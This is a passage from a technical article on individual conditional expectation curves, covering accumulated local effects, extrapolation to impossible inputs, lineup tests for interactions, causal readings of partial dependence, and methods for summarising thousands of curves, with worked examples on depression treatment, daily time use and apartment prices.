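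Linear models have neither problem. If $f(\mathbf{x}) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d$, every ICE curve for input $j$ is a straight line with slope $b_j$, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The problems come from combining correlated inputs with a flexible model. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) illustrates this with a 40-year-old who has 45 years of work experience. A flexible model will most likely predict the average salary of either 40-year-olds or people with 45 years of experience. A model with the correct formula can extrapolate well, but people mostly draw ICE curves for models whose formula they can't check.

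### Accumulated local effects

The best-known alternative comes from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version with Jingyu Zhu, 2020). Apley criticizes the PDP, but the criticism also applies to ICE curves because the PDP is their average.

Apley's example has 200 observations scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with an outcome of exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. A regression tree with 100 leaves gave a PDP for $x_1$ that was much too high at small values. Computing the PDP there combines a small $x_1$ with every observation's $x_2$, and the tree overestimates the outcome when that $x_2$ is large.

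A second version added noise and used a neural network, which explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as any model could. Yet over 50 repetitions with new data, many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. Good accuracy on held-out records therefore doesn't show that a model's PDPs are accurate, because those records lie close to the line too.

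Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes each record only slightly:

1. Divide the range of the input into $K$ intervals with boundaries $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually so that each holds about the same number of records.
2. Make two copies of each record, one with the input at the lower boundary of its own interval and one with the input at the upper boundary. Leave the other inputs alone.
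3. Subtract the prediction for the lower copy from the prediction for the upper copy.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
5. Add up the averages from left to right, then subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Before the last subtraction, the height of the curve at the upper boundary of interval $m$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \left[f(z_k, x_{Ci}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{Ci})\right],$$

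where $n_k$ is the number of records in interval $k$. As an invented example, take a model that predicts salary, in thousands of dollars, from age and years of experience. Six workers fall into three intervals of experience:

| Interval | Worker | Prediction at lower boundary | Prediction at upper boundary | Difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 years | Age 28, 4 years | 28 | 34 | +6 | +7 |
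| 0–10 years | Age 32, 8 years | 30 | 38 | +8 | +7 |
| 10–20 years | Age 38, 14 years | 40 | 46 | +6 | +4 |
| 10–20 years | Age 42, 18 years | 44 | 46 | +2 | +4 |
| 20–30 years | Age 50, 24 years | 50 | 53 | +3 | +1 |
| 20–30 years | Age 56, 28 years | 52 | 51 | −1 | +1 |

Adding up the averages gives 0, 7, 11 and 12 at 0, 10, 20 and 30 years. To centre the curve, Apley's formula assigns each worker the height at the upper boundary of their interval, then subtracts the mean of those heights from the curve. The mean here is $(7 + 7 + 11 + 11 + 12 + 12)/6 = 10$, so the final heights are −10, −3, 1 and 2.

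ICE curves over the same four boundaries would require a prediction for a 28-year-old with 30 years of experience, but ALE never uses such a prediction. ALE also keeps the effect of age out of the result, because each difference is between predictions for two copies of the same worker, both of the same age.

ALE also requires less computation, because it takes $2N$ predictions instead of $N \times K$. For a boosted tree model of income fitted to US census data on 30,162 people, Apley's laptop took about 9 seconds for each ALE plot and about 9 minutes for each PDP with 100 grid values. The PDPs looked nearly identical to the ALE plots, so correlated inputs don't always distort a PDP in practice.

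Some applied researchers now add ALE as a check. *TWICE* (2026), a study of Portuguese wages, uses it alongside PDPs because age and time with an employer are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* describes PDPs and ICE curves as most appropriate when the inputs are independent.

ALE reduces extrapolation but does not eliminate it. A copy can still be impossible, although its value differs from the real record's by at most the width of an interval, and Borgonovo and colleagues include ALE among the methods that extrapolation affects. Narrower intervals keep the copies closer to real records but leave fewer records in each interval. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured the effect of having few records per interval, using overfitted boosted trees on simulated data. For one input,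 the variance of the ALE estimate was 1.02 with all 1,250 training records and 4.66 with 250 held-out records, or two to three per interval. The variance of the PDP rose only from 0.086 to 0.112.

### What the average leaves out

ALE produces one curve for the whole dataset, so it can't show how a feature's effect differs between individuals, which is what Goldstein and colleagues designed ICE curves to do. In the table, ten more years of experience add 6,000 dollars to one worker's prediction and 2,000 to another's, but the ALE curve shows only the average of 4,000. The curve also combines changes from different people, since its steep first part comes from workers around 30 and its flat last part from workers in their fifties.

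As a result, the ALE curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has. Apley discusses the model $f(\mathbf{x}) = x_1x_2$, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Each person's ICE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line whose slope is that person's $x_2$. Among people with $x_1 = z$, the average slope is $\rho z$, and accumulating these averages gives an ALE curve of $\rho x_1^2/2$ minus a constant, which is a parabola. (The 2016 preprint omits the factor of one half.) The PDP is flat, and Apley considers it unclear whether the PDP or the ALE curve is more meaningful when the interaction is this strong.

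Like a PDP, an ALE curve can hide an effect by averaging. In the simulation with the X-shaped plot, the inputs are independent, so people with rising and falling curves appear in about equal numbers in every interval, and the ALE curve is as flat as the PDP. Delcaillau and colleagues use the same simulation and mistakenly attribute the flat PDP to correlation between the inputs, when the cause is an interaction.

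### Impossible inputs as evidence about the model

Hooker and Mentch object to methods that change one input without regard to the others. For example, shuffling pregnancy status between records makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They have the same concern about ICE plots and PDPs. To measure an input's importance, they recommend retraining the model without it or drawing its new values from those plausible for each record. For plots, they suggest approximating the model with an additive one. A later version, with Zhou as co-author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

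The main reply is that the model does make these predictions, even if the cases cannot exist. Suppose a dataset gives the floor area of each house twice, in square metres and in square feet. Model A uses only the metres and Model B only the feet, so they make the same prediction for every real house. A method restricted to possible houses can't tell the models apart, because it can't change one measurement and keep the other. ICE curves for square metres can, because they rise for Model A and are flat for Model B. The difference matters if someone converts an area incorrectly, because the two models will then make different predictions for the same house.

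Even critics of unrestricted changes acknowledge that they have some advantages. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that one importance measure based on such changes is zero exactly when the model ignores the input. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that methods restricted to realistic combinations can make correlated inputs look much less important than they are.

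*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) rejects the reply. The paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, but its argument also applies to ICE curves. Training doesn't control what a complex model does far from the data, so the model's behaviour there may be erratic and reveal little about how it depends on its inputs in general.

Both sides seem right about different uses of the curves. The predictions for impossible cases are facts about the model, and they matter if such inputs could reach it through data errors, manipulation or a change in the population. But they are a poor guide to the model's predictions for the people it will normally be used on. Goldstein and colleagues argue that differences between curves matter because they determine future predictions, but this is true only for the parts of the curves where future cases will fall.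 The distinction also matters for methods that train on altered copies as pseudo-data.

### Days that last 40 hours

Impossible cases arise easily, as in *What does a good day look like?* (Folk, Henninger and Dunn, 2026), a study of happiness. It used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous 24 hours, with 9,286 participants in 2013 and 6,196 in 2021. For each year, the study fitted a random forest to predict whether someone rated the day as better than typical or as typical. The inputs were the minutes spent on about 100 activities and eight broader measures, such as time with friends.

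To draw the ICE curves, they set an activity to 0, 15, 30 and so on up to 960 minutes for every participant, which gives 65 predictions each. But a day has only 1,440 minutes, and the 100 or so activities are mutually exclusive. If a participant reported $m$ minutes of an activity and the grid value is $v$, the activities in the altered copy add up to

$$1{,}440 - m + v$$

minutes. For someone who did no socialising, the copy with 960 minutes of it describes a day of 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. For someone who worked eight hours, the copy with no work describes a 16-hour day. The total is correct only at the value that the participant reported.

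The article describes no adjustment of the other activities. Folk and colleagues do shade the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each activity in their plots, and they note that very few people commuted for more than 90 minutes. They also write that time spent on one activity is unavailable for others, call for more research on such trade-offs, and present their results as descriptive rather than causal. The shading shows which amounts of a single activity are unusual, but it doesn't show which combinations are impossible, such as ten hours of work, eight of sleep and eight of relaxing, which add up to a 26-hour day.

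The broader measures create a different kind of contradiction. Time with family overlaps with time with one's own children, so setting family time to zero can produce a case where a parent spends two hours with their children but no time with family.

Small excesses probably do little harm, since a forest doesn't add up the minutes. The larger problem is interpreting the curves. One of the main findings is that the predicted chance of a good day doesn't change with work up to about six hours, then falls sharply. People who really work ten hours have less time for leisure, socialising and family. The copies keep those times the same, so the curve for work leaves out any effect that reducing them would have on the forest's prediction.

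A curve could respect the length of the day if the analyst moved minutes between two activities. Writing $x_W$ for minutes of work, $x_R$ for minutes of relaxing and $x_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else, we would plot

$$f(x_W + t,\; x_R - t,\; x_{\text{rest}})$$

against $t$, from minus the person's minutes of work to plus the person's minutes of relaxing. Every copy then has 1,440 minutes, and the curve describes a choice that someone could face. The analyst would have to decide which trade-offs to examine, though, as 100 activities form 4,950 pairs.

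## When does a pattern in the curves say something about the world?

An interaction in a fitted model matters to anyone who acts on the model's predictions, wherever the interaction came from. If the ICE curves for age cross in an insurer's pricing model, customers will pay premiums that follow those curves. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish understanding a model's predictions from the more ambitious aim of learning about the process that produced the data.

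Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others needs more than the curves. An interaction in the curves might be noise that the algorithm has fitted. Even if it isn't, it might reflect an association that is of little use for predicting what would happen if someone changed the input. A statistical test can help distinguish an interaction from noise, but a causal conclusion also requires knowledge of what causes what.

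### Interactions that come from fitting

A flexible model can contain interactions that the real process lacks. If a few records with high values on two inputs happen to have high outcomes, a tree can split on both inputs and make a separate prediction for records where both are high.

Correlated inputs cause the same problem even with little noise. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) warns that they can produce large spurious interactions in a highly accurate model. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ is always nearly equal to $x_1$. A model that predicts $x_1x_2$ is then almost perfectly accurate. Its ICE curves for $x_1$ are straight lines with slope $x_2$, some rising and some falling, whereas the true curves are identical parabolas.

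### The lineup test

To find out whether an interaction is more than a by-product of fitting, Goldstein and colleagues adapted a method from *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009). As in a police lineup, a viewer tries to pick out the real ICE plot from among "null plots", which are made from artificial data in which the input on the horizontal axis interacts with nothing.

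The hypothesis under test is that the true average outcome has the form $g(x_S) + h(x_C)$. The other inputs may interact with one another inside $h$, but not with $x_S$. The test has six steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data by backfitting: estimate $g$ from what $h$ leaves unexplained, re-estimate $h$ from what $g$ leaves unexplained, and repeat until both settle. Each record now has a fitted value and a residual, which is its outcome minus the fitted value.
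2. Create an artificial dataset. Keep everyone's inputs, but replace each outcome with the fitted value plus a residual drawn at random from the full list. If the size of the noise varies between records, keep the size of each residual where it is and shuffle only the plus and minus signs.
3. Fit the black-box model to the artificial data, using the same algorithm as for the real data.
4. Draw the ICE, c-ICE or d-ICE plot of this new model.
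5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $K-1$ null plots, then insert the real plot among them at a random position.
6. Ask a viewer to pick the plot that looks most different from the rest.

For instance, if a house sold for 310,000 dollars and the additive model predicts 300,000, its residual is 10,000. If we draw another house's residual of −25,000 to replace it, the artificial price is 275,000. The artificial prices contain no interactions that involve $x_S$, even if the real prices did. Curves in the null plots may still cross, but only because of noise, correlated inputs or the algorithm's tendencies. The artificial data keep the real inputs and therefore their correlations, so the null plots show how much crossing those correlations produce.

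If the hypothesis is true, the real plot is just one more plot from an additive process, and nothing except chance distinguishes it from the others. Its position is random, so it is equally likely to be at any of the $K$ positions, whichever one the viewer prefers. The probability that the viewer picks it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\text{viewer picks position } j)\cdot\frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

With 20 plots, a correct pick has a significance level of 0.05. The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what to look for, which is useful because nobody can list every way a set of curves might look odd.

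This calculation fails if the viewer has already seen the real plot. Buja and colleagues let analysts test themselves once, if the software hides the real plot's position, but not a second time, because they will probably remember its details.

The calculation also relies on the additive fit, and Goldstein and colleagues note that any discovery depends on how the analyst estimated $g$ and $h$. If $h$ follows the noise too closely, the residuals are too small and the null plots will probably vary too little, so the real plot can stand out even without an interaction. It can also stand out because $g$ missed a bend in the true relationship.

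Failing to find the real plot is weak evidence that the process is additive. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared lineups with conventional tests for faults in regression models and concluded that the tests are too sensitive, often rejecting models whose faults are too small to matter. Because lineups are less sensitive, a viewer can miss a weak but real interaction.

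More viewers can make the result more precise. Buja and colleagues suggest comparing the number of correct picks with a binomial distribution. If two of five viewers pick the real plot out of 20, the probability of at least two doing so by luck is about 0.02. But this assumes the picks are independent, which is doubtful when everyone looks at the same plots, because a real plot that looks odd by chance may look odd to all of them.

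A numerical score can also replace the viewer. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) uses an image-recognition model to score how far a plot departs from what a correct regression model would produce. With $m$ plots in total, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null plots that score at least as high as the real one}}{m}.$$

If two of 99 null plots score at least as high, $p$ is 0.03. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* had already applied the same idea to interactions. It also used an additive fit, shuffled residuals and a refitted model, but it used a numerical measure of interaction instead of a picture. In a simulation with 100 inputs, of which five interacted, the measure was clearly elevated for those five but not for the next five.

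### Depression treatments and white wine

Goldstein and colleagues applied the lineup to a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was the score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, with lower scores meaning less depression. They used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small trees, to predict this score from the treatment and 37 facts about each patient's background and medical history.

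The PDP for treatment was flat, so on average the model predicted the same score for cognitive therapy and paroxetine, but the individual curves crossed. Switching a patient's record from cognitive therapy to paroxetine changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, and doctors regard a three-point difference as clinically significant. The model generally predicted better scores with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients.

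With so many inputs and so few patients, noise could easily have produced such a pattern. In the lineup of 20 plots, however, the real one is clearly identifiable, and Goldstein and colleagues think it would stand out among more than 20. They reject additivity at the 0.05 level. Strictly, that level applies only if the person who picks out the real plot has not seen it before. Goldstein and colleagues had already seen it, as has anyone who reads the article in order, and they describe no test with new viewers.

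DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, compared real outcomes for the 154 patients in the same trial who had final scores. They predicted each patient's score under both treatments, using a regression model fitted without that patient. The model allowed the effect of treatment to vary with five characteristics, including marital status. The trial had assigned treatments at random, so some patients had received the treatment with the better prediction and others had not.

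For 92 patients, the two predictions differed by at least three points. Those who received the treatment predicted to work better for them ended 3.6 points lower on average than those who received the other. Among all 154 patients the difference was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). The comparison is probably too favourable, because earlier analyses of the same sample had identified the five characteristics, and leaving out one patient at a time doesn't correct for that.

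Evidence from other patients would be more convincing. *Predictors of Response to Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* cites earlier studies suggesting that marital status predicts better results from cognitive therapy than from medication or interpersonal therapy. In its own trial, being married or cohabiting was the most robust predictor of a good response, but the trial could not show whether these patients would have done equally well with another treatment.

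Goldstein and colleagues consider the evidence from the wine lineup much weaker than that from the depression lineup. Two of the 20 wine plots, both in the bottom row, have a wider range and more curvature than most of the others. One is the real plot for pH and the other is a null plot. A viewer who chose the real one would still have a result at the 0.05 level, the same as in the depression lineup. A panel of viewers could reveal the difference, because their choices would probably be split between the two wine plots.

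The null plot also shows that a neural network can produce curves of this kind from additive data. The opposite trends for strong and weak wines may therefore come largely from the network.

### When an average curve shows a causal effect

An interaction that passes the lineup test is probably present in the process that produced the data, but it may still reflect an association. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when a PDP shows a causal effect. They noticed that its formula is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

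$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \sum_{x_C} E[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C]\,P(X_C = x_C).$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone intervened and set the input to $x_S$ for the whole population. The right side takes the average outcome for each combination of the other inputs and weights it by how common that combination is. A PDP computes the right side with the model's predictions in place of the true averages and the records in place of the population.

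Pearl's formula, called back-door adjustment, is valid only if the other inputs meet a condition, which is easiest to state with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A confounder influences both the chosen input and the outcome. A mediator lies between them, so the input affects the mediator and the mediator affects the outcome. A back-door path is any route between the input and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the input, such as the route through a confounder. The back-door condition requires that

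- none of the variables in $x_C$ is an effect of the chosen input, whether direct or indirect, and
- the variables in $x_C$ block every back-door path.

Including a confounder in the model blocks the path through it. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path unless the model includes the collider or one of its effects. Adding an input can therefore introduce bias.

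As an invented example, suppose that blood pressure equals, apart from noise,

$$60 - \text{exercise} + 0.5 \times \text{weight} + 0.5 \times \text{age},$$

with exercise in hours per week, weight in kilograms and age in years. Each weekly hour of exercise lowers weight by 2 kg. Younger people exercise more, so people who do an extra hour are on average two years younger. Age is a confounder and weight is a mediator. An extra hour lowers blood pressure by 1 point directly and by another point through weight, so the total effect is −2.

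| Inputs in the model | Slope of the ICE curves per hour of exercise | What the slope includes |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and age | −2 | The total effect |
| Exercise only | −3 | The total effect, plus 1 point that is due to being younger |
| Exercise, age and weight | −1 | Only the direct effect, because weight stays fixed |

Within each model, all the ICE curves are parallel, so the PDP has the same slope as they do. Even if each model is the best possible one for its inputs, the plots don't show which slope is the total effect. The model with all three inputs predicts most accurately, but its curves show only half the effect of taking up exercise. Selecting inputs for accuracy, as people who build predictive models usually do, can therefore make the curves worse estimates of a total effect.

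Zhao and Hastie found a reversal of this kind in the Boston housing data. Prices are generally higher farther from the city's employment centres. But a random forest's ICE curves, which hold the other inputs fixed, fall with distance, mostly within the first two units of the distance scale. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay more to live near work if everything else is equal, while crime and other features of central districts lower prices there. Distance affects those features, so on this account they are mediators, and the ICE curves leave out the part of distance's effect that passes through them.

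Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose curves that let the mediators change. In their example, parental income $P$ affects school funding $F$, and both affect graduates' salaries $S$:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}.$$

In a record with $P = 1$ and $F = 2.1$, the noise in $F$ is 0.1. A model that has learned the salary formula predicts 1.1 for this record. When $P$ falls to 0.5, the ICE curve keeps $F$ at 2.1, and the prediction rises to 1.85. The alternative recalculates $F$ as $2 \times 0.5^3 + 0.1 = 0.35$, and the prediction falls to 0.10.

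Both results are correct for that model, but only the recalculated one includes the loss of funding. Loftus and colleagues prove that ICE curves show only the direct effect of an input on the model's predictions, which may differ from its direct effect in the world. When they fitted a random forest to data from these formulas, its curves for $P$ rose with $F$ fixed, although the true direct effect is negative. This probably happened because the forest partly used $P$ as a substitute for $F$, which is closely related to it.

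The analyst needs a causal model of the inputs to recalculate a mediator, but *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a model can be hard to identify in practice. Zhao and Hastie also rely on judgement when they interpret the effect of air pollution on Boston house prices. They assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. The forest's curves drop sharply at one level of pollution, but we can't tell from the curves whether pollution or a missing confounder causes the drop.

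A mistake about causes can be dangerous. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because these patients went straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have sent patients with asthma home.

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so there is no back-door path into the treatment. The other inputs in the depression model describe the patients' backgrounds and medical histories, which the treatment could not have changed. The back-door condition therefore holds by design, and the flat PDP is a reasonable estimate of the average difference between the treatments.

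Marital status, however, was not randomised. If the interaction is real, married patients benefit more from cognitive therapy than unmarried patients do, but getting married would not necessarily change which treatment suits a patient. Marital status may be a sign of something else, such as having support at home.

### One patient's other outcome

Goldstein and colleagues write that switching the treatment in a patient's record shows how the same patient "might have responded" to the other treatment. This outcome is counterfactual because the patient didn't receive that treatment. But even with a perfect model and a randomised trial, an ICE curve gives only the average outcome for patients with the same recorded inputs.

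Suppose that among patients with a certain record, half of those given paroxetine recover, as do half of those given cognitive therapy. Their ICE curve for treatment is flat. The choice of treatment may make no difference to any of them, or half may recover only on paroxetine and the other half only with cognitive therapy. A trial would give the same results in both cases, because each patient receives only one treatment.

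*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an example with a continuous outcome. A treatment changes person $i$'s outcome by $1 + x_i + z_i$, where the data include $x$ but not $z$. Both variables have mean zero, with standard deviations of 1 for $x$ and 3 for $z$. If their correlation is −1/3, the average of $z$ among people with a given $x$ is $-x$, so the average effect is 1 at every value of $x$. A perfect model's ICE curves all rise by 1, and no lineup test could find an interaction. Yet if $x$ and $z$ are normally distributed, the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the treatment lowers the outcome of roughly 36 percent of people.

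Trials can sometimes reveal such hidden differences. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) notes that if outcomes vary more in one arm of a well-run trial than in the other, the effect can't be the same for everyone. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) shows that data can also put bounds on individual effects. For example, if 90 percent of patients recover with a drug and 20 percent without it, between 70 and 80 percent recover only if they take it. In the earlier example, where half recover with each treatment, the range is 0 to 50 percent.

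A treatment's effect on one person may not be a single number. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, consider a new curriculum whose effect on a pupil's test score could vary with the day, the run of the study and errors in marking. They find that reasonable definitions of the effect can give opposite signs for the same pupil, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

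Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that treatment decisions should not depend on counterfactual outcomes at all. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend ordinary decision theory, which compares the expected outcomes of the available treatments. This seems right for choosing a treatment, and ICE curves from a trial can supply the predictions. One patient in the analysis by DeRubeis and colleagues, an unmarried and unemployed 56-year-old, had a predicted score of 13.0 with cognitive therapy and 18.6 with medication. The difference is a reason to prefer cognitive therapy, but it does not guarantee a 5.6-point benefit. Even for the treatments patients actually received, the predictions were wrong by 4.9 points on average.

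## How can thousands of curves be summarised?

A plot with one ICE curve per row is readable for a few hundred rows, but with tens of thousands the lines merge into a solid band. In *SpICE*, da Silva, Alvarez-Castro and colleagues (2023) had this problem with models that predict asking prices for 70,817 apartments in Montevideo, and making the lines transparent did not help enough.

An obvious way to summarise thousands of curves is to draw only some of them. The software package h2o draws only ten, however large the dataset, by choosing records at the deciles of the outcome. These records cover low, middling and high outcomes, but their curves may not include every shape in the dataset. Suppose 5 percent of the records have falling curves, the rest have rising ones, and a curve's direction is unrelated to the record's outcome. The chance that all ten selected curves rise is then $0.95^{10}$,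 or about 60 percent.

For their own plots, da Silva and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,000 curves, stratified by deciles of the outcome. A group making up 5 percent of the data would contribute about 250 curves to such a sample, but a group of seven unusual apartments would still be missing from about 60 percent of samples. Yeh and Ngo (2021), in *Bringing a Ruler Into the Black Box*, point out that plotting a subset can hide outliers and overfitted extrapolations, which are often what a model auditor is looking for. They add that nobody can inspect a separate plot for each of a million inputs.

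### One number per input

Yeh and Ngo propose a number called ICE feature impact, which uses every curve. With grid values $z_1 < \dots < z_K$, it is

$$\text{FI}(x_S) = \frac{\sigma_S}{N(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=2}^{K} \left| \frac{f_i(z_k) - f_i(z_{k-1})}{z_k - z_{k-1}} \right|,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the input. The fraction is the slope of one curve between two neighbouring grid values. We drop its sign, average over all steps and all individuals, and multiply by $\sigma_S$ so that inputs measured in different units are comparable. In a linear model, the result is the absolute coefficient that the input would have if its standard deviation were 1.

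As an example, take A and B from the simulation with the X-shaped plot and add an invented person C, whose curve rises and then falls:

| | Prediction at −1 | At 0 | At 1 | Slopes | Average slope | Average absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 | +5, +5 | +5 | 5 |
| B | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5, −5 | −5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| All three | | | | | 0 | 4.33 |

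The ordinary average is zero because A cancels B and the two halves of C cancel each other. Absolute slopes don't cancel, and their average is 4.33. The input is uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.58 and its feature impact is $0.58 \times 4.33 \approx 2.5$.

This number would be the same if all three curves rose steadily with a slope of 4.33, so Yeh and Ngo add two others. Heterogeneity is the standard deviation of the slopes across individuals at each step, averaged over the steps, and it is zero for an additive model. Non-linearity is the standard deviation of the slopes along each curve, averaged over the individuals, and it is zero if every curve is straight. Both are again multiplied by $\sigma_S$. In the example, heterogeneity is about 2.5 and non-linearity is about 0.6, so the curves differ a lot from one another but are mostly straight.

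Yeh and Ngo tried the method on a random forest that predicts biopsy results for 858 patients in Caracas from 32 inputs, most of them related to cervical cancer risk. With each measure scaled to total 100 across all inputs, age had an importance of 17.8 by the forest's own measure but a feature impact of only 3.4. Molluscum contagiosum, a viral skin infection, had an importance of 0.1 but a feature impact of 9.8. They explain that importance reflects how much an input helps the model classify patients, whereas impact reflects how much it changes the predictions.

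The second result may reflect the formula more than the effect of the infection. Almost every patient has the value 0, and the mean replaces missing values. Suppose one patient in 500 has the infection, so a missing entry becomes 0.002. If the prediction changes by 0.01 between 0 and 0.002, the slope on that step is 5. Between 0 and 1 the slope cannot exceed 1, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The formula gives both steps equal weight, so a trivial change in the prediction over a tiny step can dominate the average. An evenly spaced grid avoids this for continuous inputs.

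*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* computes an importance measure for each curve and summarises the results with a similar pair of numbers, their mean and standard deviation. The mean captures effects that a measure based on the PDP misses. The standard deviation reflects how strongly an input interacts with the others but doesn't identify which ones.

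### Grouping similar curves

Clustering replaces thousands of curves with a handful of averages, each for a group whose curves look alike. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, also attaches a short description to each group. The algorithm treats one input at a time:

1. Compute the slopes of every ICE curve between neighbouring grid values.
2. Treat each curve as its own cluster, then keep merging clusters with similar slopes until a chosen number remains.
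3. For each cluster, find the yes-or-no question about a single input that best separates its members from everyone else.
4. Merge clusters whose questions use the same input and direction and have nearly the same threshold.
5. Plot the average curve of each remaining cluster next to the PDP.

Comparing slopes matters because two parallel curves can be far apart in height. When Britton compared heights instead, the groups were visibly wrong.

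One test used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme. The PDP for the hour of the day has peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. The algorithm separated out a group described as "not a working day", in which rentals rise more steadily and the peaks are much weaker. It found this group without an analyst first suspecting that working days mattered, which colouring the curves by a second input would have required.

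Britton checked the descriptions against the H-statistic, a standard measure of interaction between two inputs that compares their joint PDP with the sum of their separate PDPs. In the bicycle data, 65.7 percent of the descriptions used one of the three inputs that interacted most strongly with the plotted input, compared with 27.3 percent expected by chance. In two smaller datasets, the figures were 60.5 percent compared with 30 percent, and 64.2 percent compared with 23.1 percent. The descriptions therefore carry information about interactions, although more than a third named an input outside the top three.

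A second test is less convincing. Britton tried to reconstruct the model's predictions by reading each record's value off one plot per input and adding up the contributions. The grouped curves did better than PDPs on all three datasets and better than ICE curves on two, and Britton suggests that averaging removes instabilities in the individual curves. But a single raw ICE curve already gives the model's exact prediction for its record, so the error may come from adding the contributions. For $f(\mathbf{x}) = x_1x_2$ and a record with both inputs equal to 1, the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ each contribute 1 if both grids are centred on zero. The total is 2 instead of the correct prediction of 1 because the sum counts the interaction twice.

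The apartments in Montevideo have a natural second basis for grouping, which is where they are. SpICE, short for spatial ICE, combines two distances between apartments $i$ and $j$. The first, $d_0(i,j)$, compares their smoothed ICE curves in both height and slope, and the second, $d_1(i,j)$, is the distance on the map. After rescaling both to be comparable, the algorithm measures the spread within a cluster $C$ of $|C|$ apartments as

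$$I_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{2|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in C}\left[(1-\alpha)\,d_0(i,j)^2 + \alpha\,d_1(i,j)^2\right],$$

if all apartments have equal weight. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the total spread least. With $\alpha = 0$ only the curves matter, and with $\alpha = 1$ only the map does. da Silva and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.5$ and four clusters as a compromise.

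They varied floor area in a random forest that predicts the logarithm of the price per square metre. In all four clusters, larger apartments cost less per square metre. The fall is small and almost linear in the two clusters that cover mostly wealthier neighbourhoods, and larger and curved in the two that cover mostly poorer ones. If, for example, doubling the area lowered the price per square metre by 13 percent in one district and 29 percent in another, the total price would rise by 74 percent in the first and 42 percent in the second.

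The map makes the result easy to communicate, but the clusters reflect more than differences in effect. Because $d_0$ includes the height of the curves, the algorithm can separate cheap apartments from expensive ones even when their curves are parallel, and the clusters do follow the city's price gradient. Applying the method to centred curves would show how much of the grouping comes from interactions.

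### Splitting the data into regions

VINE groups the curves first and describes the groups afterwards, so a description may fit its group badly and two descriptions may overlap. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) avoids this by considering only groups that have a simple description. It grows a decision tree on the other inputs, choosing each split to make the curves within each resulting group as nearly parallel as possible.

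They centre each curve by subtracting its own average over the grid, which avoids relying on a single reference value. Call the result $\tilde f_i$. For a group of individuals $G$, the remaining disagreement between the curves is

$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in G}\left[\tilde f_i(z_k) - \bar f_G(z_k)\right]^2,$$

where $\bar f_G$ is the average of the centred curves in $G$. The algorithm tries every threshold on every other input and keeps the split with the smallest $R(\text{left}) + R(\text{right})$. It then splits each side in the same way until the improvement stops or a preset limit applies. Each final region gets its own PDP. Herbinger and colleagues prove that $R$ depends only on interactions with the plotted input, and that if it reaches zero, all the centred curves in a region are identical.

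Their first example has 500 simulated records from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 8X_2 + 8X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_1 > 0] + 16X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 = 0] + \varepsilon,$$

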